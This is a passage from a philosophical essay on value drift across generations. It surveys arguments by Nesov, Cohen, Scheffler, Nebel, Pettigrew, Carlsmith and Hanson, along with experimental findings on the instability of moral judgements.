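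Nesov's *Value Deathism* was a reply to both Goertzel and Hanson. People who believe they cannot escape death often persuade themselves that it is not the end, or that it is a good thing. Nesov thought that Goertzel and Hanson were treating value drift in the same way. Whether anyone can prevent a loss is a separate question from whether it is a loss. He added that gradual change only looks more acceptable than sudden change because people mistake it for business as usual. If both end with the same values in charge, the future is equally bad by our current values.

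This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks drift is acceptable because it is hard to stop. It is weaker against Hanson, who could agree that drift is a loss and still think that preventing it would require giving up too much. Nesov is right about gradual change if only the result matters. But people living through slow change have more time to argue about it, so more of the change may come from reasoning that the earlier generation would endorse, and that part would not be drift.

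### The objections in the comments

The reader who asked whose values Nesov meant suspected that the two sides were discussing different values. Goertzel and Hanson seemed to mean modern Western values, while Yudkowsky seemed to mean the core common to all civilizations, such as the view that it is wrong to stab someone who has just saved your life. History shows that values of the first kind can change a great deal without making the future worthless, but it offers little reassurance about the core, which has never yet been lost and which Bostrom's futures directly threaten. However, protecting a core that medieval Muslims and modern Westerners share is a much smaller project than preserving everything we now value, and the reader admitted that neither set of values was easy to describe precisely.

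Another reader granted that drift is bad but pointed out that some people already want their values to change. This reader expected to change in response to future events and welcomed it, because decisions about the future should be made by agents who have seen it and reflected on it. If the reader did not live to be one of those agents, others could decide. On this view, present people want much of the change that Nesov feared. The objection is good, but it covers only successors who have seen the future and reflected on it. Competition would have selected the workers in Bostrom's second future for their output, whether or not they had reflected on anything.

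Someone else tried to state the idea as a rule that a future is good if its people like it and their tastes came from ours by "honest" drift. One reply was that an empty world would satisfy this rule. Defining "honest" also brings back the question of which changes the earlier population would endorse.

Another critic rejected the idea of a shared destination and compared humanity's values to its musical tastes, a collage that changes as people join and leave. Nesov replied that they were misunderstanding each other rather than disagreeing. People revise factual beliefs when they learn more, he argued, and can likewise expect to look back on a choice and see that another would have been better, even if they cannot yet tell which. The critic still denied that careful thought leads everyone to a common core of values. Nesov's analogy does not settle that point, because two people, or two idealizations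 of one person, could each see their own choices improving while their values moved further apart.

### The fixed standard in Nesov's argument

Nesov told another commenter that by "our values" he meant "a fixed idea" that does not depend on the future. A defender of this view compared the idea to a complicated program whose output we only partly know. Our current values are like that partial knowledge, which we can revise without changing the program. Someone asked whether the values people discover in this way could diverge. The reply was that this fixed standard determines the direction of discovery, although nobody can know that direction in advance. This reply assumes that there is only one direction.

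If there is a single standard, Nesov's conclusion is almost true by definition. A future that is best by our values cannot be worse, by those values, than a future designed to satisfy different ones. If several standards are admissible, the same reasoning shows only that each of them ranks some future at least as high as the drifted one. They need not pick the same future. Suppose that the Muncie mother's two idealizations, one favouring family loyalty and the other independent judgement, give four futures these invented scores:

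| Future | Score by loyalty | Score by independence |
|---|---|---|
| Best for loyalty | 10 | 2 |
| Best for independence | 1 | 10 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 |
| Drifted | 4 | 5 |

Preventing drift by building the future that is best for loyalty makes things better by one standard and worse by the other, so it is not determinately an improvement. The mixed future is better than the drifted one by both standards, so choosing it would determinately be an improvement. Whether Nesov's conclusion survives indeterminacy therefore depends on whether such a mixture is possible. If the two values interfered with each other so much that the mixed future scored only 3 by each standard, no alternative would be determinately better than drift.

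## Reasons to preserve values that do not depend on idealizing them, 2011 to 2019

Nesov's argument against drift relies on ranking whole futures by a single standard, so it has a problem if there are several. But people often want to keep something without ranking futures. A family may refuse to exchange an old house for a slightly better one without asking what they would want if they were fully informed. If they have a good reason to refuse, and a similar reason applies to values, then step 2 of the argument is false. The case for preserving values would then not have to appeal to idealized values, so their indeterminacy would matter less.

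### Cohen on keeping what is valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a college owns a statue worth 5 units of value. It could acquire a second statue worth 5, or destroy the first to make way for one worth 10. A utilitarian who cares only about total value is indifferent, since the college ends up with 10 units either way. Cohen thinks the college has a reason to keep the old statue, because destroying it to make way for a more valuable one treats it as a mere container for value.

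He distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for reasons other than the amount of value in it. Something has *particular value* when a person values it as the particular valuable thing it is. For example, a stranger can see a reason to save a medieval manuscript. Something has *personal value* when a person values it because of its special relation to her. A stained recipe book, for instance, may matter only to the granddaughter of the woman who wrote it.

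Conservatism of this kind can cover practices, traditions and institutions as well as objects. Someone who opposes drift could therefore say that a present custom, such as caring for aged parents at home, is valuable and worth keeping even if our descendants would replace it with something slightly better. She would not need to predict what anyone would want on reflection. But she would still need the custom to be valuable, and if she thinks that value depends on attitudes, she must say whose attitudes make the custom valuable. If her answer is "ours, after reflection", step 2 applies again.

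It is also unclear how strong Cohen's reason is. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a blog post about an earlier version of the essay, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. The bias plausibly justifies refusing a small improvement, but without some idea of its strength, nobody can tell whether it also justifies preventing a change that our descendants would regard as a very large improvement.

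Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a source of value. The old statue would then have a value greater than 5. On this account, an old custom has an advantage over a new one, but the new one can acquire a history too.

### Scheffler on attachment and the future

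Samuel Scheffler puts more weight on the attitude of valuing. Most people believe that other people's friendships are valuable, but they value their own in a further sense. They are distressed when a friend is harmed, and they see reasons to help that friend that they don't see for helping an equally admirable stranger. Scheffler thinks this kind of attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed. A woman cannot be as attached to children she may have one day as to the children she has. So a bias towards existing things is part of valuing anything, and he doubts there is a rational alternative.

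In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) argues that we have reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity to want humanity to survive and flourish into the distant future. All of these reasons depend on what we already value, so he thinks we don't first have to work out which possible population would be best. This is one way to respond to Enoch's challenge to idealization, because it relies on the attachments people actually have, though Scheffler still requires that the objects of those attachments be worth valuing.

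In a critical review, Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler only points out that future generations already matter to us, whereas the usual approach tries to show that they should matter. Scheffler could answer that attachment to something worthwhile creates reasons, as friendship does. That seems right about friendship, but less obviously right about someone who wants to shape the values of people she will never meet.

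Scheffler's conservatism may also favour less preservation than it first appears to. He describes human beings as a creative species that is always developing new ways of living and "new dimensions of value", and says that caring about humanity's future means caring that this unpredictable activity continues. Someone with that attachment has a strong reason to prevent Bostrom's future without consciousness, but little reason to object to what happened in Muncie.

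### Telling conservatism apart from status quo bias

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) discusses status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. Nebel's opening example is the American consumers who rebelled in 1985 when Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Economists usually call the bias irrational, but Nebel argues that idealization cannot show that it is. Experimenters have found the bias in people who seemed to have all the relevant information, so learning more might not remove it. A theorist could require ideally rational people to ignore which option is current, but this would assume that which option is current is irrelevant.

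Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect irrational cases. If someone opposes changing a quantity in one direction, the test is whether she would welcome a change in the other. Suppose a Muncie mother of 1924 opposes the move towards autonomy, and also opposes making children more obedient than they already are. She has to explain why Muncie in 1924 happened to have the right amount of obedience. If she can't, we should suspect bias. Nebel points out that, on Cohen's principle, she can explain her opposition to both changes by saying that either would damage an existing way of life that has value. She need not claim that it is the best possible one.

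Not every preference for the status quo passes the test this way. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value of its own. So conservatism, unlike bare status quo bias, requires that something valuable be at stake.

People find this distinction harder to apply to themselves because they tend to think that existing things are good and that older things are better. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that Cohen's principle is this known bias turned into a theory, which would make the intuitions behind it poor evidence. Nebel shows that status quo bias can be rational if the principle is true, but he says he has given no new argument for the principle itself, which leaves this objection largely unanswered.

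His account also allows preferences to reverse. People may rationally prefer an existing valuable thing to a possible replacement, and then prefer the replacement once it exists. Applied to Muncie, this gives the mothers of 1924 a reason to keep emphasizing obedience and the women of 1978 a reason to keep emphasizing autonomy.

Nebel's later paper, *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), treats a similar result as a problem for Cohen. In Nebel's example, All Souls College, Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the new institution has some value, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to preserve it and no reason to change it back. Scheffler's view does better at first, because people may still be attached to the old college and not yet to the new one. But attachments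 change, and Nebel finds it implausible that we should stay loyal forever to whatever we valued first. This kind of reason to resist drift is strongest before the change and may disappear once the change is complete.

### Whether this rescues resistance to drift

Cohen and Scheffler mostly discuss keeping the things people value, while value drift is a change in the valuing. A heritage trust can maintain a cathedral for centuries after the devotion that produced it has died out. Practices depend more closely on people's attitudes, since a friendship cannot outlast the friends' concern for each other, and a religion without believers is only a collection of texts and buildings. So conservatism supports keeping some attitudes alive as parts of valuable practices, but not keeping them in their current proportions or giving them control of the whole future.

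Nebel suggests a third version, on which we should preserve something worth caring about when preserving it is good for it. This works well for people, since nobody should kill a person and replace them with a slightly happier one. But values can drift between generations without anyone being killed, and it is hard to say what would be good for a value such as obedience.

Present attachments also conflict. A Muncie mother attached to both loyalty to the church and tolerance might have to decide which to protect. Some attachments, like the Greek attachment to slavery, deserve no protection at all. Whoever chooses among these attachments is idealizing again if she asks which of them would survive better information. She could instead go by how strongly people now feel, or let them vote, but then she would also protect attachments that rest on factual mistakes, like the old disapproval of lending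 at interest. An intermediate position would correct only clear errors of fact. That is still a modest idealization, but its results may vary much less than those of full reflection.

Even if a generation knows what it wants to keep, its descendants will have the same kind of reason to keep what they have. These reasons are consistent, just as two parents can each have good reason to favour their own child without thinking the other is mistaken. Scheffler accepts that reasons can also depend on one's position in time. According to Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler’s stance on time neutrality* (2025), a notice of his later book, his example is an author who will write six good books in her life and cares how many are still ahead of her. But a reason that depends on a person's position gives people in other positions no reason to comply. Conservatism can therefore refute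 step 2 without refuting step 5, because present people may have a reason to resist drift without having any privileged claim over their descendants. Hanson would later call such a preference mere partiality.

### Pettigrew's weights

If each generation has its own reasons, a decision that affects several generations might have to take all their values into account. Richard Pettigrew developed a rule of this kind for a single person whose values change. In his main example, Aneri must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She now values conformity only slightly more than independence, so police work would frustrate her. But research on how people adjust to their jobs suggests that, if she joined, she would come to value conformity more and be content.

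Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a manuscript that became a book in 2019, treats Aneri as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self assigns a value to each career. Aneri gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the career with the higher weighted average. Pettigrew uses these numbers:

| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career |
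|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If *w* is the weight of the future self, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are, so Aneri should join the police if *w* is greater than 1/4. For example, police work scores about 7.3 with equal weights of 1/3, but only 5.2 if *w* is 1/5.

Aneri uses the values that her selves actually hold or will hold, and idealizes none of them. However, Pettigrew finds very few rational constraints on how she weights them. If nothing settles whether the weight *w* should be 0.2 or 0.3, it is also indeterminate which job she should take. The indeterminacy is now in the choice of weights instead of the choice of an idealization. Pettigrew finds this less worrying than it may sound, because he thinks people may set their own weights, and he tries to give them considerations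 to use.

Equal weights can favour making peace with an oppressive society even when a person could have improved it. If the table's first row described learning to approve of the oppression, and its second row a successful campaign against it, equal weights would again favour the first. Pettigrew therefore thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves whose values are closer to one's present values. He also thinks people sometimes owe weight to the past. Roshni, a young woman slightly inclined not to go to university, may let her dead grandmother's wishes decide the matter, because her grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her.

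### From selves to generations

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew's short restatement of the view, mentions that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future. The following extension to value drift is a reconstruction. The three selves become an earlier generation, the present one and its descendants. Conservation becomes a policy of passing on present values, and police work becomes letting them drift. The arithmetic is the same, so preservation is the better choice if the descendants' weight is below 1/4.

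But there may be many generations of descendants. If a hundred of them share a total weight of 1/4, each has 1/300 of the combined weight of the earlier and present generations. If all 102 generations count equally, drift scores about 17.7 and preservation still scores 6. The result also depends on measuring everyone's values on a common scale, which is difficult for one person and harder for people centuries apart. If the descendants' 18 should be a 9, the threshold rises from 1/4 to 4/7.

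Aneri may discount a future self who shares few of her values, since she will have to become that person, but a generation has a weaker excuse for discounting descendants who disagree with it, because they are other people. Generations are in much the same position as a group of captives Pettigrew imagines, among whom the power to decide for everyone passes from one to the next. He thinks each captive has a duty to consider the others' preferences when it is their turn to decide.

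Pettigrew does not count something as a sacrifice if the person making it intends to receive compensation. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice if she taught Roshni to give her the option of going to university. If she did it to make Roshni go, it was an investment, and Roshni owes it no weight. By the same rule, a generation that pays for schools and research its descendants will use earns a claim on them if it leaves them free to choose their values, but not if it aims to perpetuate its own.

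The present generation can also influence what its descendants will want, and so how highly they will rate the future they get. In a version of Bostrom's second future, the workers might love their drab labour and rate that future at 18. If the workers were given enough weight, Pettigrew's rule would recommend creating that world. He considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. Loving dull work does not seem impermissible in that way, so excluding these workers would require a further standard for judging values.

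## Idealized values are called indeterminate, and some say nothing is then lost, 2021

One way to judge values, including those of workers who love drab labour, is to ask whether people would keep them after thinking things through. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith examines the view that such reflection can supply a standard for values. This view had been his best guess about the nature of value, and many people he knew took it for granted. He concludes that, without some strong empirical assumptions, reflection can't provide a privileged standard, even a subjective one.

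He calls the view "idealizing subjectivism". It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization. The word "because" separates the view from realism. A realist could agree that fully informed people would value friendship, because they would notice its value, whereas a subjectivist thinks friendship is valuable because they would value it.

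The view is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what matters to them. One of Carlsmith's characters, Alfred, wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Another, Harriet, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the cases. Alfred only needs to learn a fact, but Harriet and Giovanni may already have all the facts, so correcting them through idealization requires choosing which of their attitudes should give way. Carlsmith wonders whether the view gets too much of its appeal from cases like Alfred's.

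He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" into its code. Someone could make Clippy cleverer and check that its goal had stayed the same, but anyone who can read the goal in the code doesn't need an idealization to find out what Clippy values. Human beliefs, habits and desires are too tangled for anyone to read a person's values directly. Nobody can require an idealization to leave those values unchanged, because on this view they are whatever the idealization produces. This is awkward for opponents of drift, who would like to say that reflection reveals a population's values while drift replaces them.

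A version of Carlsmith with full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines that this "galaxy Joe" wants a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which is a little like happiness or abstract jazz but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns that this would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become an alien. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may call it brainwashing, but she will think it opened her eyes if she reads it.

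### Three ways to choose the idealization

Carlsmith first tries to specify the idealization without referring to the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But the same process could turn a dog into a galaxy-sized mind, and few owners deciding whether to put down a dog would defer to that mind. The order in which a person learns things might also affect which values she ends up with, even if she eventually learns everything. And if she cannot determine which of two ultimate aims to prefer from some of the facts, she will not be able to determine it from all of them. This last objection is the most damaging because it would hold even if order made no difference.

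Specifying the procedure in more detail requires value judgements. In *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together, but someone has to decide how to weigh simplicity against intuition. One suggestion is to borrow the standards that work in science. Carlsmith replies that if simplicity helps scientists, it is because the truth is often simple, and the subjectivist believes there is no independent truth about value to find. A procedure in which many copies of a person debate and vote would need rules too. A comment on the essay points out that the setting could also matter, since someone who reflects while the world is paused has no poverty to relieve or disaster to prevent, which could lead her to different commitments.

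The idealization procedure could instead be whichever one the person now favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as about everything else, and her choice might depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. If she has a settled preference, it is unclear why it should overrule her other attitudes. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire, for example, is just another desire. This approach also implies that people can't be wrong about which procedure to use. Some might favour a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently deceived, and it is natural to object that they wouldn't choose it if they understood more.

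That objection leads to Carlsmith's remaining option, the idealization that the person would choose if she were idealized. This is circular until someone says how to idealize her. One could require only that the procedure be *self-ratifying*, meaning that the person who comes out of it endorses it. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. Someone who gets her values from a procedure will usually approve of it, because it leads people to pursue those values. A person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could describe the experience as seeing the light. The novel that makes egoists passes the test, and a novel that made altruists would probably pass it too, so passing it is no reason to prefer one novel to the other.

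Value drift would usually pass the test too, and so would successfully preventing it, because almost everyone is glad to have the values they have, as Carlsmith observes in discussing the Greeks.

A reader on LessWrong suggested a stricter test, in which a person idealizes herself in small steps and each version approves the next step before taking it. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. The test would rule out the egoist novel for an altruist who knew what the book would do to her. But the reader conceded that the method works best for the first few steps, which remove obvious problems such as the risk of catastrophe. Even these steps, the reader added, could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. A person might also approve of either of two different next steps, and a hundred approved steps could leave her with values that the original person would have rejected.

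Carlsmith also finds he can always imagine one more check. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would settle a question, he sees no reason not to ask for a hundred copies, or a billion years. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, but the process needs one to reach a verdict.

These arguments, which build on those of Sobel, Rosati and Enoch, support the claim in step 3 that nothing singles out one idealization. They give less support to the claim that different idealizations lead to different values. Carlsmith thinks path dependence is likely enough to worry about, but allows that a wide range of procedures might lead to nearly the same values.

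### Tolerating indeterminacy, or choosing

Carlsmith suggests people may be able to live with a great deal of indeterminacy, as they already do with vague words like "bald". He thinks none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. He might also be right to think that any of these selves would make a better world than he would without further reflection. People who disagree about which voting system to use can still unanimously reject one that makes everyone lose horribly.

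If this is right, step 4 fails for some drifted futures even though step 3 is true. But calling only some idealized selves "plausible" needs a justification. If someone excludes an idealized self because it eats bricks, its absence from the group isn't evidence about whether eating bricks is good. She needs to exclude it because of how it came about, for instance through a blow to the head, and then see whether the remaining selves agree. Carlsmith expects them to agree about some things, but he doesn't say how much.

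Carlsmith develops at greater length the response that people partly create their values. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. She then acquires full information and asks what to do. Under her theory, she should do whatever she would do in her present situation, which doesn't help her decide. Carlsmith, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Ruth Chang, calls this way of thinking "passive". He thinks that at some point she has to choose without trying to match a standard, and that this is true throughout reflection as well as at the end.

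A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend may reject that self, even if every idealization leads to it. Carlsmith imagines a civilization of ghostly copies of himself, who explore every idea and way of living for as long as they like. He would trust their early reports more than his own opinions, but trust them less as they became harder to understand. He treats the copies as advisers, none of whom has the final say.

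A reader of the essay asked why such choices shouldn't be arbitrary, given that everyone starts from desires they did not choose. Carlsmith accepted that they might be, but he thought choosing a career feels different from picking one of two identical bales of hay, even if neither choice has a right answer. When he imagines choosing between the puppies and galaxy Joe's machines, he hopes he isn't making a giant mistake, a hope that is hard to explain if nothing could make the choice mistaken.

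This response weakens step 2 when applied to drift. People who oppose drift could commit to tolerance, for example, without first showing that a uniquely correct idealization would favour it. But, as with Cohen's conservatism, their descendants could commit to different values in the same way. Carlsmith is also writing about individuals, and a city has not made a choice when half of it commits to obedience and the other half to autonomy.

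### Whether reflection settles moral views

If careful reflection usually led people to stable views, whatever the order of their thoughts, convergence would be more likely. Professional philosophers should be a favourable test, since they have spent years reflecting on moral examples. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one case, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts.

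In a later discussion, Schwitzgebel (2015) reports that 73% of the philosophers who read Push first rated the two acts morally the same, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. People tend to condemn flipping the switch if they have just condemned pushing, but they still condemn pushing after accepting the switch.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases pushed in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among respondents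 with doctorates and a competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Some participants read a variant of Push, called Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the man.

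Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, and 24% when Switch came first. This effect of order was not significantly smaller among philosophers, philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or people told to reflect, although the instruction to reflect did make people less likely to rate the cases equally. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 56% rated the cases equally when Push or Drop came first and 26% when Switch did.

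The effect on principles did not recur in the larger study, where 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Only 66 philosophers had taken part under conditions close to the earlier experiment's, too few for a good comparison. The result matters for drift because a principle is closer than a verdict about a boxcar case to what people usually mean by a value.

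Velleman had worried that the same facts might move people differently when presented differently, and the study also found this. Participants chose, for example, between saving 200 of 800 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving them all. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, but only 32% did when the options described how many would be saved. In six studies with 719 participants, Rebekah Sager and co-authors found similar reversals. People who judged two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few, but people who judged the acts side by side ranked them the opposite way.

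Critics have questioned what the order effects mean. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that people may learn something from the first case that makes it reasonable to judge the second differently. Schwitzgebel replied that experts were unlikely to learn much from such familiar examples, and that the objection didn't apply to the question about double effect, which came after all the cases. But the effect on that question failed to recur in 2015. Regina Rini thought that philosophers who already had opinions should have remembered them, and suggested that many had none. When Schwitzgebel pointed out that philosophers who claimed stable opinions were affected just as much, she answered that people dislike calling their professional opinions unstable. Still, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later work has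 confirmed the effects among philosophers.

Some moral judgements depend less than others on the order in which cases are presented. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects judgements only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the previous case involved an act they reject. The larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman mostly fits this pattern. On a seven-point scale of badness, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, while the rating of Push stayed between 5.2 and 5.5. This gives modest support to Carlsmith's suggestion that people's possible selves could disagree about much and still reject the same things. The support is modest because people who judge pushing a man in front of a boxcar consistently may not judge a future civilization consistently.

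### Changing answers and defending the wrong ones

Order effects show that people can answer differently, but they don't show whether the same person changes her mind over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% crossed the scale's midpoint. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

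If these changes came from further thought, they would not undermine reflection. The researchers therefore brought 241 participants back for a third round and found that people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the changes in ratings. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes may have been measurement error.

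Unreasoned change of this sort is weaker evidence for step 3 than it may appear. If a woman's answers vary randomly around a settled opinion, an idealization could average many of her answers, and different idealizations would then agree. Step 3 requires changes that build on one another, so that an accident early in reflection leads to different conclusions. Three rounds of the same questions can't show whether that happens.

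People can also fail to notice that they are defending a view they rejected a few minutes earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. A strip of paper on the form then peeled away and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two that the trick had reversed.

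Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing which answers the trick had reversed, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who described their moral convictions as strong in general were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

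This experiment bears most directly on Carlsmith's second option, which relies on people's present attitudes. If someone will sincerely defend whichever answer she believes she gave, her present attitudes may not determine an idealization. But the participants had been deceived about their answers and trusted the form in front of them. Hall and colleagues also suggest a more charitable interpretation, that people are more open to opposing views on hard questions than surveys show.

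None of these experiments comes close to ideal reflection. In the longest condition of the 2015 study, the typical participant spent 98 seconds on the first boxcar case. An idealized person would have unlimited time, consider the cases in every order, and know about order effects. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post proposed telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making people keener to be consistent. He added that stable answers could still be wrong.

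A better test of convergence would randomly assign people to read the same books and meet the same critics in different orders over several years, then measure whether their values had moved closer together. If their values had moved apart, that would support path dependence but would not establish indeterminacy. The existing experiments do undermine the assumption that expertise has already removed these influences. Philosophical training is one of the longest periods of moral reflection people undertake, and it made no detectable difference to the size of the effect.

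### The wager on convergence

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Lukas Gloor, who was writing a series of posts against moral realism, describes how someone might argue for acting as if reflection converges when the evidence is so incomplete. If different ways of reflecting converge, a person who trusts her present convictions too much may miss the values they converge on. If they don't converge, "it doesn't matter – all outcomes would be on the same footing." On this argument, she should defer to reflection because she may gain by it and cannot lose.

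Gloor rejects this as a rule for everyone. He thinks it makes sense for people whose values are still largely undefined, such as someone who wants to help others but has no view about what makes a life go well. A person with firm convictions can lose something she thinks is worth fighting for and get in return only the somewhat arbitrary result of one procedure.

Some algebra, which is not in Gloor's comment, shows where they differ. Let *p* be the probability of convergence, *G* what the person expects to gain by deferring if there is convergence, and *L* what she expects to lose if there isn't. Deferring is worthwhile when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. The wager assumes *L* is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough. Suppose instead that *p* is 0.2, *G* is 10 and *L* is 5. The expected gain is then 2 and the expected loss is 4, so she should keep her convictions.

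This calculation works only if *G* and *L* are on the same scale, although one measures success by values she has yet to discover and the other by values she already holds. Gloor argues that they are comparable. Convergence would matter to her because she would feel drawn to certain goals after reflecting as well as she could, and a person with firm convictions already feels drawn to her goals in the same way. He concludes that reflection matters to someone in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to change her mind. She can also choose a conservative procedure, which fills in the gaps in her views without changing her central convictions.

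Carlsmith replied that greater confidence plausibly favours more conservative forms of idealization. He added that people who are very uncertain about their values might prefer them too, and that conservatism may be reasonable in general. This goes further than Gloor, who thought a very uncertain person has almost nothing to lose.

The experiments suggest that people are poor judges of how firm their convictions are, which is some reason to be careful with Gloor's reply. Philosophers who claimed stable opinions were swayed as easily as the rest. But an opinion about boxcars may have little in common with a commitment that has organized someone's life for decades. Gloor also assumes that the person is not making an easily identifiable mistake. If a Muncie mother is certain about obedience only because she thinks obedient children find work, she would gain from learning more, however firm she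 feels.

The second half of the wager and the move from step 3 to steps 4 and 5 in the argument about drift both rely on the inference that if there is no single endpoint, all outcomes are equally good. Carlsmith's brick-eaters are a counterexample. His idealized selves might disagree about nearly everything else and still all prefer a world of puppies to a world of chewed bricks.

Even where idealizations disagree, the outcomes need not be equally good. If two futures were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But in the earlier table of scores for the Muncie mother, if the future that is best for loyalty gained a point by both standards, her two idealizations would still disagree about whether it beats the future that is best for independence. So indeterminacy doesn't show that she should be indifferent between the two futures, or that she would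 be mistaken to go by what she now cares about. Someone who insists on step 2 can still deny that the mother's present convictions count, but they then need an argument for that step, and the difficulties Carlsmith raises for idealization make one harder to find.

The wager would be a poor argument for being relaxed about drift, because it recommends deferring to reflection, and drift is by definition change that does not come from reasoning the earlier population would endorse. If reflection converges, drift could carry people away from the values they would have reached, and if it doesn't, the wager implies that they lose nothing by having guarded against drift. Anyone who accepts both parts of the wager therefore has a reason to protect reflection from drift, unless they are certain that reflection won't converge or protecting it would require too great a sacrifice.

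## The argument is turned against resisting drift, 2022 to 2026

Hanson doubts that there is much to protect. In 2010 he called it acceptable for our descendants' values to deviate from ours. He explained his reasons at length in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future* (Hanson 2023), after chatbots such as ChatGPT had made many people anxious about AI. He argued that the future was never going to share our values, even without AI. Humans are culturally very plastic, he wrote, and their cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, which he expects to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, two years would bring as much cultural change as a century does now. People alive today might then have to live alongside human descendants whose values they find alien.

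Most people who responded to Hanson worried far more about AI systems with alien values than about such descendants, and he thought they could barely explain why. But they could be consistent by worrying about both, so consistency doesn't require them to relax. Part of Hanson's case for relaxing is historical. If long-run change has been good on balance, he thinks that is partly because people didn't see the changes coming, since they would probably have voted against most of them if they had. He also has a more philosophical reason, which is close to step 3.

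### Which causes of our values to keep

*Which Of Your Origins Are You?* (Hanson 2023) begins with the claim that people absorb most of their values from their local culture and add their temperament, their experiences and perhaps some thought. The resulting values are detailed enough for the situations people will probably meet, but very vague about all the others. Most people would hardly know what to do if they were given a choice picked at random from all possible choices. Someone who asks what she wants from a very strange future therefore has to extend her values beyond the situations in which she acquired them.

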